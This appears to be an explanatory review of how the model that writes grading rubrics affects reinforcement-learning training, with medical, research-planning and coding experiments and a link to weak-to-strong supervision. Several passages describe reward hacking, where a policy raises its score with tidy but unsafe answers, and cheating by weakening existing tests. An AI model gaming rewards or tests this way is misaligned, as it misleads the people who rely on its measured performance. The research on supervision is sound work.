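# How far model-written grading rubrics depend on the model that writes them, and whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones

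## Rubrics, graders and three meanings of "limited by the supervisor"

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight for each. Teachers have long marked essays this way. AI developers now use rubrics to train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on tasks where no computer program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Experts write some of these rubrics, but a large set can take hundreds of physicians or bankers, as Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues note in *Rubricon* (2026), so developers often have a language model write them.

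When one model writes the rubric used to train another, the writer's ability might limit what the training can achieve. This concern is greatest when the model being trained is the more capable of the two. The problem then resembles the broader AI safety problem of people supervising systems that know more than they do.

### Why use a rubric at all

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or code that must pass tests. Researchers call training on such scores "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". This method fails for requests such as medical advice or a research report, because many different answers can be good and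 a bad one can have faults that an automatic comparison with an answer key would miss.

Before rubrics, developers had two main ways around this. One was to train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives any new answer a single score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit to superficial features, such as length or formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. The other was to ask a language model for a score. The model then applies its own unstated standard, and *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the resulting judgments unreliable and inconsistent.

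A rubric is a written grading standard. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) ask that its criteria be explicit, organised, independent, and checkable in a way another grader could reproduce. Anyone who dislikes the result can then find the criterion responsible and change it, which isn't possible with a reward model's single number.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GPT-4o as the *rubric writer*. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, they gave it the question and a reference answer (a trusted answer from the dataset) and asked for a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. This is the *policy*, the usual term for the model that reinforcement learning trains. It wrote sixteen answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, the *grader* (many papers say "judge"), scored them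 with the rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, made answers that scored above the average for the sixteen more likely and the others less likely.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid correction is risky. Two of the rubric's seven criteria have the top weight of 5. They require the answer to apply the formula and to recommend about 150 mEq. Explaining why a partial correction is safer has weight 4, and interpreting the patient's base deficit has weight 2. The figure of 150 comes from the reference answer, and a rubric writer without that answer would have had to know the clinical practice already.

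### Scoring an answer

The grader passes or fails the answer on each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria passed, divided by the total weight of all criteria:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ passes it and 0 if it fails. The division keeps scores between 0 and 1, so rubrics with seven and twenty criteria give comparable rewards. A mathematics problem with a known solution is the special case with a single criterion, "matches the correct answer", and a weight of 1.

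Suppose somebody asks how to make garlic-infused olive oil at home. An invented rubric with four criteria might grade two answers like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that garlic in oil can cause botulism and must stay refrigerated | 4 | pass | fail |
| Gives workable quantities and a method | 3 | pass | pass |
| Recommends a type of oil and explains the choice | 2 | fail | pass |
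| Sets out the steps in numbered order | 1 | fail | pass |
| Score | 10 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Answer A wins, as it should. Now suppose the rubric writer did not know about botulism, or did not think of it, and left out the first line. The weights then add up to 6. Answer A scores 3/6, or 0.50, and answer B scores 6/6, or 1.00. The ranking has reversed even though the grader judged every line correctly. A policy trained on this rubric would drift toward answers like B, which are tidy and look complete but could put someone in hospital. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises its measured score without doing the task better.

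A criterion that every answer passes shrinks the relative differences between scores. If "mentions garlic" is added to the original rubric with weight 4, and both answers pass it, the scores of A and B become 11/14 and 10/14, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore want a rubric to have only as many criteria as it needs, where the needs include separating better answers from worse and covering the faults that models actually commit. They also ask for *headroom*, meaning that the rubric should still distinguish between answers from future, stronger models.

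Some rubrics give faults a negative weight, and Tkachenko and colleagues then divide the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights only. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, the divisor is 8. Dividing by 6, the sum of all three weights, would give a faultless answer a score of 8/6. Other developers give the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall this way, but they could no longer tell how much each criterion counted.

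### Where ability and outside information enter

A model's ability can matter in three roles, as the rubric writer, the grader or the policy, and weakness in each causes a different failure. A weak writer leaves the botulism line out of the rubric. A weak grader passes an answer that only advises "a cool cupboard", even when the rubric includes that line. A weak policy never produces an answer with the warning, so all sixteen attempts fail the criterion and training has no success to reinforce. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use separate notation for the three roles, partly because methods that write a new rubric for each question depend on both the writer and the grader being reliable. One model can still fill two roles. In *SIGMA* (2026), the policy grades its own answers one criterion at a time and is instructed to ignore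 every other quality of the answer.

Outside information can make up for ability that a model lacks. Reference answers are the clearest example. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses human preferences: it gives the rubric writer several answers sorted from best to worst and has it explain what makes the higher ones better. *RubricRAG* (2026) looks up rubrics for similar questions and gives them to the writer as examples. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the writer sees only the instruction, but the grader has tools. The policy's own attempts can also be a source, since they show which mistakes it makes.

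A less obvious source of information for a rubric writer is the knowledge that one model is better than another. Tkachenko and colleagues collect answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compare how often each passes a given criterion. If the weak model passes clearly more often, they discard the criterion as probably misguided. This check needs no expert, but it adds information beyond the writer's own knowledge. When a small model is reported to write rubrics as good as a large one's, the result may depend partly on such added information.

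### Distilled rubrics and distilled rubric writers

*Distillation* means passing a strong model's ability on to a weaker one, and with rubrics it can happen in two ways that sound alike.

A *distilled rubric* records what a strong model knows about one task so that weaker models can grade it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had a frontier model read Taiwanese examination papers once and extract a rubric for each question. Cheaper models then did the repeated grading, although nearly all of the rubrics' benefit came from the official answers in them.

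A *distilled rubric writer* is a small model trained on a strong model's rubrics so that it can write new ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes RubricGen-4B, which learned from 19,000 pairs of prompts and rubrics generated by the larger Qwen3-32B. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B on rubrics for 3,000 prompts and compares different sources for those rubrics.

If a strong model wrote a distilled rubric for the garlic question, the rubric already includes the botulism line, and the grader only has to apply it. A distilled rubric writer has to write the rubric without the strong model's help. It may have learned what a rubric looks like, with one requirement per line and sensible weights, and still not know that garlic in oil is dangerous. Good results with distilled rubrics are therefore not evidence that a small model can take over writing them.

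### Weak supervisors and strong students

Research on weak supervision began with something simpler than rubrics, namely labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models were available for the purpose, so they let a weak model stand in for the people. The procedure at OpenAI had three steps:

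1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task, and have it label new examples. This is the *weak supervisor*, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a larger, more capable model on those labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

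*Weak-to-strong generalisation* means that the student does better than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. To measure how much better, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70, then PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number. Because PGR is a share of a gap, it should be read alongside the scores behind it. A supervisor at 78, a student at 79 and a ceiling of 80 also give 0.5, although the student gains only 1 point instead of 10. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still reports its results on this scale.

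Burns and colleagues hope that a strong student can outperform its supervisor by drawing on what it learned before training on the supervisor's labels, though they grant that it might simply copy the supervisor, errors included. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge. The student's *misfit*, or how far it ends up from the labels it trained on, is important in later mathematical accounts.

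These results do not automatically carry over to rubrics. A label is a verdict on one example, which the student learns to predict. A rubric has to work on answers its writer has never seen, some perhaps better than any the writer could produce, and the policy gets only a score for each attempt. PGR is also hard to measure for rubrics, because the comparison run that sets its ceiling needs correct labels, and rubrics exist largely because many tasks have none. In medicine, physicians' rubrics can stand in for correct labels, but they are themselves judgments.

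### Three claims

Somebody who calls a model "limited by its supervisor" may mean any of the following:

1. A rubric cannot contain criteria that neither its writer nor its sources could supply.
2. Better writers produce better rubrics in practice.
3. A policy cannot become better than its rubric writer.

The cases that follow test each of them, and the claims need separate tests because none of the three settles the others.

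Almost by definition, a rubric cannot contain criteria that nobody could supply, but it may also omit much that its writer knows. *The Rules of the Game* observes that when a model writes a rubric in a single call, coverage depends entirely on what it manages to list in that call. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write rubrics, ranked eight models' answers with them, and compared the rankings with those from experts' rubrics. A first draft gave an average rank correlation of 0.359, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After GPT-5.1 revised the rubrics in two rounds of finding omissions and deleting bad criteria, the correlation was 0.428. The model had not reached its limit in the first draft, though some of the gain may have come from the strong and weak example answers that guided the revisions.

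The claim that more capable models write better rubrics describes a tendency, and it is still unclear how strong that tendency is and whether a reference answer removes it. Gunjal and colleagues conclude from their comparison that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues expect their method to yield better rubrics as models advance. Both could be right even if the writer's ability does not set a limit, because a better writer might help every policy a little, including policies already stronger than the writer.

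Only the last claim implies a cap on the policy, and it does not follow from the other two. Checking is often easier than doing. An editor can list what a good obituary needs and still be unable to write one as well as the best obituarist. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit this asymmetry in creative writing, without human preference data or a stronger teacher, and human readers preferred the trained model to its starting version 70.5% of the time. A policy may also have learned things that the rubric omits. If it already warns about botulism, training on the defective garlic rubric might leave the warning in place, since including it loses no points, or might replace it with content that earns points.

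Testing for a cap requires a measure of quality from outside the rubric. A policy could score 1.0 on a rubric where the writer's own answers would score 0.8, and still give worse answers than the writer, if it got the extra points by reward hacking.

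## Medical rubrics written by six different models

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the choice of rubric writer matters by training the same policy several times with the same grader and training method, each time on rubrics from a different model. The study first appeared in July 2025 and used models from 2024 and early 2025. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the scores are useful for comparing these rubric writers, but they don't measure what today's models can do.

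### The test and the training

The questions came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria (*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, 2025). A grader model checks each reply against the criteria for its conversation. Some criteria subtract points, and the total is divided by the positive points only (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Gunjal and colleagues kept 1,000 conversations for testing and drew their training questions from the rest.

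The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 8.2 out of 100 before training. It was a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. The instruction-following version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 23.6.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, give the formula for an answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly GRPO encourages or discourages that answer:

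$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the sixteen answers to the same question. Only differences between those answers' scores affect the advantages. If one rubric scores every answer 0.4 higher than another does, the advantages are identical. Leniency alone therefore does no harm, but a rubric does harm if it puts answers in the wrong order or fails to separate them.

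GPT-4o-mini, again the grader, read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10.

### The six writers

Six models wrote rubrics from the question alone. One of them, o3-mini, also wrote rubrics with a reference answer in view.

| Rubric writer | Reference answer | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | no | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 32.7 |
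| Qwen-72B-Instruct | no | 32.7 |
| o3-mini | no | 32.4 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | no | 31.9 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | no | 31.1 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best result, as one would expect if more capable models write better rubrics. This pattern does not hold among the other five models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rubrics did better than the 32-billion one's, and came within a point of those from the model ten times its size. The results for all five models are within 1.6 points of each other.

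Differences this small may be noise. Gunjal and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison, but rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers scored 35.9 here and 37.2 in another set of their runs that apparently used the same settings. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), three runs of the same medical rubric training with different random seeds ended 0.7 to 4.1 points apart, depending on the measure. The order of the lower five writers therefore means very little, and even GPT-4o's 1.5-point lead over the next writer could be luck.

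### What the reference answer adds

HealthBench includes an ideal answer, vetted by clinicians, for 4,203 of its conversations. Showing o3-mini such an answer raised the policy's score by 3.5 points, about as much as the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of the six rubric writers. The difference between 3.5 and 3.1 is too small to trust.

A second comparison set model-written rubrics beside human ones and beside training without any rubric:

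| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Overall mark from a grader that sees the reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| Overall mark from a grader that sees only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4 |

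This comparison used about 3,500 conversations, while the comparison of writers used about 4,000 for training, and neither has error bars. The score of 35.9 appears in both and probably comes from the same run. Rubrics without reference answers scored 32.0 in one and 32.4 (for o3-mini) in the other, so large gaps between the two tables are likely to be real, but gaps of about a point are not worth interpreting.

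The reference answer also helped when there was no rubric. A policy trained with a grader that saw the reference answer and gave an overall mark scored 31.7, almost level with the 32.0 from rubrics written without a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric-trained policy as significantly better than this baseline, but the margin is 0.3 points, and the policy trained on rubrics from Qwen-32B-Instruct scored below the baseline.

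Training on human rubrics worked no better than training on rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer. This is a good result for o3-mini, because HealthBench scores the policy on physicians' criteria, which should have favoured the policy trained on human rubrics. The result may not hold elsewhere, since the RubricBench benchmark found a substantial gap between experts' rubrics and models'.

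In its own summary of the work, Scale AI stresses that expert guidance improves rubrics but leaves out the comparison of the six rubric writers. That comparison suggests that a developer would do at least as well with good reference answers as with a more capable model to write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues allow the reference answers to come from stronger models as well as from human experts, and if a stronger model writes them, the method still depends on a stronger model.

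### What a 7B writer contributes

Qwen-7B-Instruct is about the same size as the policy and belongs to the same family, but its rubrics still brought the policy to 31.9, 8 points higher than direct marking without a rubric or a reference answer. This rubric writer is probably the Qwen2.5 version, whose own answers score 23.6. If so, the policy also finished about 8 points above the model that wrote its rubrics, which suggests that a policy can become better than its rubric writer, at least on this benchmark.

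This isn't purely weak supervision, though, because the grader, GPT-4o-mini, was stronger than the smallest rubric writers. When it gives an overall mark, it can draw on medical knowledge that the rubric lacks. That can't be the whole explanation, since it had the same knowledge when it marked answers directly and the policy reached only 23.9. The smaller model's rubric somehow helped the larger model tell good answers from bad ones.

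Some of that help may have had little to do with medicine. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a generic rubric, identical for every question, which asks whether the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. With GPT-4o-mini giving an overall mark, this rubric led to a score of 29.0, about 5 points above direct marking. So a fixed checklist with no medical facts may account for more than half of the 8 points. The main experiment, with about 20,000 medical questions, makes this less certain, because the generic rubric led to a score of 24.7 and direct marking to 24.9. But the reward in that experiment was the sum of separate verdicts on the generic criteria, and perhaps a generic checklist only helps a grader that can weigh everything together.

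Removing parts of the rubrics written for individual questions also changed the scores little. Complete rubrics from o3-mini scored 37.2, compared with 35.6 with only the essential criteria, 37.6 without the weights, and 38.4 without the criteria on common mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor criteria on mistakes because predicting how an answer will go wrong takes human intuition and expertise. If they are right, the part of the rubric that is hardest to write was contributing nothing, which would help to explain why six quite different models produced rubrics with such similar results. A better writer might produce criteria on mistakes that improve the score.

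The overall mark could also have hidden differences between writers. In the main experiment, GPT-4o and o3-mini both wrote rubrics with reference answers in view:

| How the reward was computed | GPT-4o's rubrics | o3-mini's rubrics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 29.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded scores.) A grader that only adds up verdicts cannot make up for a missing criterion, so the choice of rubric writer should matter more with such a grader. It did, but this comparison covers only one pair of writers. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, o3-mini's rubrics did better with both kinds of reward, although the error margins are large.

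### Changing the grader

In another set of runs, Gunjal and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed the grader. The scores are again those of the trained policy.

| Grader | With rubrics | Without rubrics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

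The 7B model was clearly the worst grader without rubrics and the second best with them. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics let small graders approximate the supervision of larger ones, because checking a list of simple criteria is easier than judging a whole answer. But the 14B model gained almost nothing from rubrics, which doesn't fit this explanation. Size alone doesn't predict the ranking of the graders or of the rubric writers.

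Stronger models had written these rubrics, so the 7B grader was applying their knowledge. In the comparison of writers, GPT-4o-mini did the grading when the 7B model wrote the rubrics. The study never tested a 7B model in both roles, which would have been a harder test of whether a weak supervisor is enough.

A further experiment tested graders without training a policy. OpenAI's o3 rewrote ideal answers from HealthBench to make them slightly worse, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People screened the rewrites to confirm that they were worse. Graders ranging from a 3-billion-parameter model to o3-mini then rated both versions. With rubrics, graders of every size preferred the original more often, and the smallest improved most. Rubrics written with a reference answer helped more than those written without one, but the test probably favoured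 them, because the model writing the rubric seems to have seen the same answer that the grader was supposed to prefer.

### Newer writers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, ran a similar comparison with rubric-writing models from 2025. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote criteria for the same 5,166 prompts, most of them medical, using reference material where it existed. They then trained Qwen3-4B with these criteria, using Qwen3-32B as the grader. The main test was HealthBench-Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, on which Qwen3-4B scored 6.3 before training. They also had the three rubric-writing models answer the test questions.

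| Rubric writer | Writer's own score | Score of the policy trained on its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.7 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 23.6 |

The writers' own scores differ by up to 27.1 points, but the policies trained on their rubrics score within 2.5 points of each other. Zhu and colleagues used one training seed per writer, and their final model's score had a standard deviation of about 1 point across three tests, so the order of the writers is again uncertain. The clearer result is that a writer's benchmark score is a poor guide to the value of its rubrics.

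Two of the three policies also scored higher than their rubric writers, one of them beating Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 13 points. But the 4-billion-parameter policies did worse on average over six medical tests, including HealthBench-Hard, scoring between 47.5 and 48.9 while the writers scored between 59.6 and 65.4. On MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.2 and the policy trained on its rubrics scored 14.3, slightly below the 16.6 it had before training. Rubric training apparently taught the policy to write answers that score well on HealthBench without giving it the writer's medical knowledge.

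Combining the writers had a larger effect than switching between them. Zhu and colleagues kept only criteria that all three had proposed independently and that a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had checked for errors. A policy trained on these criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench-Hard, 6.7 points above the policy trained on the best single writer's criteria. In a blind review of 17 questions, two medical experts rated 99.3% of the combined criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single writer. However, the combined policy's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell to 45.3, while the single-writer policies all stayed above 80. A later change to the training method recovered most of that loss.

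### Agent safety and research plans

Outside medicine, *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared three strong models as rubric writers. It trains agents, meaning models that act through software tools, to refuse potentially harmful requests or handle them carefully. One test case is an instruction to clear "unnecessary files" from a phone. GPT-5.1 writes the rubrics, and ordinary programs check every type of criterion except whether the agent refused, so a strong grader has little opportunity to make up for a weak rubric.

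Loye and colleagues had people revise GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 tasks, then scored the same attempts with the revised rubrics, GPT-5.1's originals, and rubrics that Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B wrote independently. On a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1, scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of the human-revised rubrics by 0.115 on average, Gemini-3-Pro's by 0.127 and Qwen3.5-397B's by 0.136. This comparison favors GPT-5.1, because the people started from its rubrics. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the resulting scores differed from one another by 0.120 on average, about as much as scores changed when people revised its rubrics.

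The three models' rubrics gave broadly consistent scores, but all three models are large, so the comparison doesn't include a weak writer. Loye and colleagues also didn't train policies on the rubrics from Gemini-3-Pro or Qwen3.5, and average differences in score are an imperfect substitute for such training. For example, the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, but under GRPO, lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the training.

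Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, did include a weak writer, and the writer mattered a good deal. They train models to plan research. Normally, Qwen3-235B extracts the goal, background, method and experiments from a published paper. The question comes from the goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes the rubric for judging a plan. Wang and colleagues replaced each model in turn with the much smaller Qwen3-8B and trained Qwen3-1.7B on the resulting data. They tested it on proposing methods ("innovation") and designing experiments ("design").

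| Training data | Innovation | Design |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 10.76 | 8.58 |
| Strong extractor, strong rubric writer | 14.16 | 10.45 |
| Weak extractor, strong rubric writer | 13.19 | 9.78 |
| Strong extractor, weak rubric writer | 12.16 | 9.27 |

Using a weak extractor lowered the score by 0.97 points on innovation and 0.67 on design, while using a weak rubric writer lowered it by 2.00 and 1.18. Training had raised the scores by 3.40 and 1.87 points, so the weak rubric writer removed about 60% of the gain. Wang and colleagues explain the larger drop by saying that writing a good rubric takes scientific judgment, whereas extraction mostly means finding what the paper already contains.

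Outside information helped less here than in the medical experiment. When Wang and colleagues dropped the criteria based on the reference answer and kept those based on the question alone, the scores fell by 0.97 and 0.21 points, less than with the weak writer. Evidently, a reference answer doesn't always make up for a weak writer.

The training method may explain part of the contrast with HealthBench. These runs used self-distillation, in which one copy of the policy is given the rubric and a second copy learns to predict the same words without it. No grader is involved in this training, so a poor rubric affects the policy directly. The test also favours the strong writer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it graded the final answers too, and a policy trained on its rubrics may have learned to produce answers that this model scores highly.

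## Software rubrics written by strong and weak coding agents

HealthBench scores a policy on physicians' criteria, so the medical experiments judged rubrics with another rubric. Software allows a more independent check because developers can run a program to see whether it passes its tests. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (SWE means software engineering), used such tests to compare seven models as rubric writers. The choice of writer made a much larger difference in these experiments than in the medical ones.

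A fixed policy wrote several solutions to each problem, and the rubric scores determined which one was submitted. Because the comparison involved no training, it avoided the noise of separate training runs, but the policy also had no chance to learn to exploit the rubrics.

### Choosing one patch out of sixteen

The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each problem has a description of the bug or missing feature, a copy of the code from before the fix, and hidden tests. A solution is a *patch*, meaning a list of lines to add and remove. The procedure has four steps:

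1. The rubric writer works as an agent inside the project. For up to 30 turns it can search the code, open files and run commands, but it has no access to the hidden tests, the developers' own fix or the project's history. It then saves a rubric file with criteria weighted from 1 to 3.
2. The policy, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, makes 16 separate attempts at the problem.
3. The grader, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, passes or fails each patch on each criterion. It sees the problem description, the patch and the rubric, but not the rest of the code. A patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it passes.
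4. The patch with the highest score runs against the hidden tests.

The criteria cover whether the edits are in the right place, are no larger than necessary, do what the description asks, and avoid cheating (such as weakening existing tests). They also cover whether the code should behave properly when it runs.

| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 65.6% |
| Rubrics from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro | about 54% |
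| GPT-5's direct judgment of each patch, no rubric | 50.2% |
| The patch most similar to the other fifteen | 47.6% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B or Meta's Code World Model | about 45% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-32B | about 43% |
| Random choice | 39.6% |

For a third of the problems, none of the 16 patches works, so even a perfect choice would leave them unsolved. A rubric can therefore improve on random choice by at most 26 points. Rubrics from the three best writers achieved a little over half of that gain, those from the open coding models about a fifth, and those from Qwen3-32B about an eighth. With 500 problems, each solve rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The gap of 9 to 11 points between strong and weak writers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 45% and 43% could be.

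GPT-5 chose better patches when it judged each one without a rubric than when it applied criteria written by the weak models Qwen3-Coder or Qwen3-32B. In the medical experiment, however, a 7B model's rubrics helped a stronger grader. The results may differ because GPT-4o-mini gave each medical answer an overall mark, while GPT-5, when using a rubric, only gave verdicts on separate criteria and so could not account for anything the rubric missed.

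Qwen3-Coder wrote both the patches and the rubrics that GPT-5 used to grade them, and its rubrics still beat random choice by about 5 points. Rubrics can apparently help somewhat even when their writer is no stronger than the policy.

### What the stronger writers did differently

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including the number of criteria. Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 20 per problem on average, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. In a later account of the work, the researchers give the example of two patches that meet 18 and 15 of 22 criteria. A rubric with only five criteria might give both the same score.

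But Gemini 3 Pro's rubrics were much shorter than Sonnet's and worked about as well. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length more directly by changing only the rule for the number of criteria. On 44 problems from one project, they compared rubrics averaging 10, 12 and 23 criteria. At all three lengths, a working patch had about a 75% chance of outscoring a failing patch for the same problem. The test is small, but it suggests that the long rubrics some capable models write don't succeed because of their length.

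Another suggested reason is the detail that rubrics include from the code. Sonnet 4.5 wrote some rubrics from the problem description alone and others after exploring the project. For a bug in how a parser handles comparisons such as "less than", one criterion written without access to the code was "Targets code paths handling relational operators in the parser without touching unrelated operators". A criterion written after exploring the code required a `visit_Compare` method in the class `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. For a bug in how some documentation displays keyboard keys, the criterion written without access required a change to the file that generates the HTML, and the one written with access named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`.

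A grader that sees only the patch can easily check for a named method, but may not know which "code paths" the vague criterion refers to. However, the criterion that names a method fails a patch that fixes the bug correctly in another way.

Sonnet wrote both versions in each of these pairs, so they show the effect of access to the code rather than of a stronger writer. Access explains little of the gap between writers. When Sonnet wrote its rubrics without access, the solve rate on Qwen3-Coder's patches fell by 1.4 points to about 53%, which is still about 8 points higher than with the rubrics Qwen3-Coder wrote with full access. On a second set of patches, from Qwen3-32B, the solve rate fell by 4.0 points without access.

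Sonnet may have done so well without looking at the code because it remembered some of the developers' fixes, which would have served as reference answers. SWE-bench Verified is public, and an OpenAI audit that Gerek and colleagues cite found evidence that models had been trained on its problems.

Gerek and colleagues looked for signs of this in rubrics from the newer Sonnet 4.6. Working patches scored 0.87 on average when they resembled the developers' fix and 0.78 when they didn't. The gap could come from the model remembering the fix, or from criteria that are too specific for other reasons. The rubrics still ranked the differently written working patches above failing ones 76% of the time, so they measured more than similarity to a remembered solution.

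The stronger writer's criteria also led to more consistent verdicts. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 criteria from Sonnet and 100 from Qwen3-32B five times each. Its verdict changed at least once on 2 of Sonnet's criteria and 9 of Qwen3-32B's. These counts are small, and each writer's criteria came from only 20 problems.

Another comparison used the rubrics to score the developers' own patches, which all pass the hidden tests. A low score for such a patch probably means that the rubric requires things a correct fix doesn't need. Average scores ranged from 0.87 with Opus 4.5's rubrics to 0.67 with Qwen3-32B's. Gemini 3 Pro's and Qwen3-Coder's rubrics gave almost identical averages, 0.81 and 0.80, but differed by about 9 points in problems solved. High scores for good patches aren't enough to show that a rubric works, because a rubric full of undemanding criteria would give bad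 patches high scores too.

Being a frontier model was apparently not enough to make GPT-5 a good rubric writer. Its rubrics gave the developers' patches the second-highest average score, 0.84, but as the policy made more attempts, the share of problems solved using its rubrics levelled off earlier than with rubrics from the three best writers.

### Missing rubric files

The weaker models sometimes failed to produce a rubric that could be used for grading. Qwen3-32B produced a valid file for only 74.6% of the problems. For another 18.2%, formatting errors made the file unreadable, and for the rest there was no usable file. Code World Model produced a valid file for 69.4% of the problems, compared with 97.8% for Sonnet 4.5. When a file was missing or invalid, every patch for that problem scored zero.

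This is a failure to use the tools, and it doesn't show that the model judges code badly. Its effect on the results depends on what happens when all 16 patches tie at zero. Suppose that the choice is then effectively random, and that the affected problems are no harder than the rest. If $x$ is the percentage solved when Qwen3-32B did produce a rubric, then

$$0.746\,x+0.254\times 39.6=43$$

and $x$ is about 44. On these assumptions, missing files explain only about 1 of the 11 points between Qwen3-32B and the best writers. The same calculation gives about 47% for Code World Model, which is still below GPT-5's result without a rubric.

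If a missing file counted as an unsolved problem, Qwen3-32B's valid rubrics would have solved 58%, more than Sonnet's. But this is hard to reconcile with the low scores its rubrics gave the developers' patches. The averages for those patches must leave out missing files, at least for Code World Model, whose average of 0.80 would be impossible if 30% of its scores were zeros. If the same holds for Qwen3-32B, its average of 0.67 reflects poor criteria, not missing files.

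### Changing the grader

Raghavendra and colleagues also kept Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and Qwen3-Coder's patches fixed and changed the grader.

| Grader | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.6% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 54.2% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 54.3% ± 2.3 |
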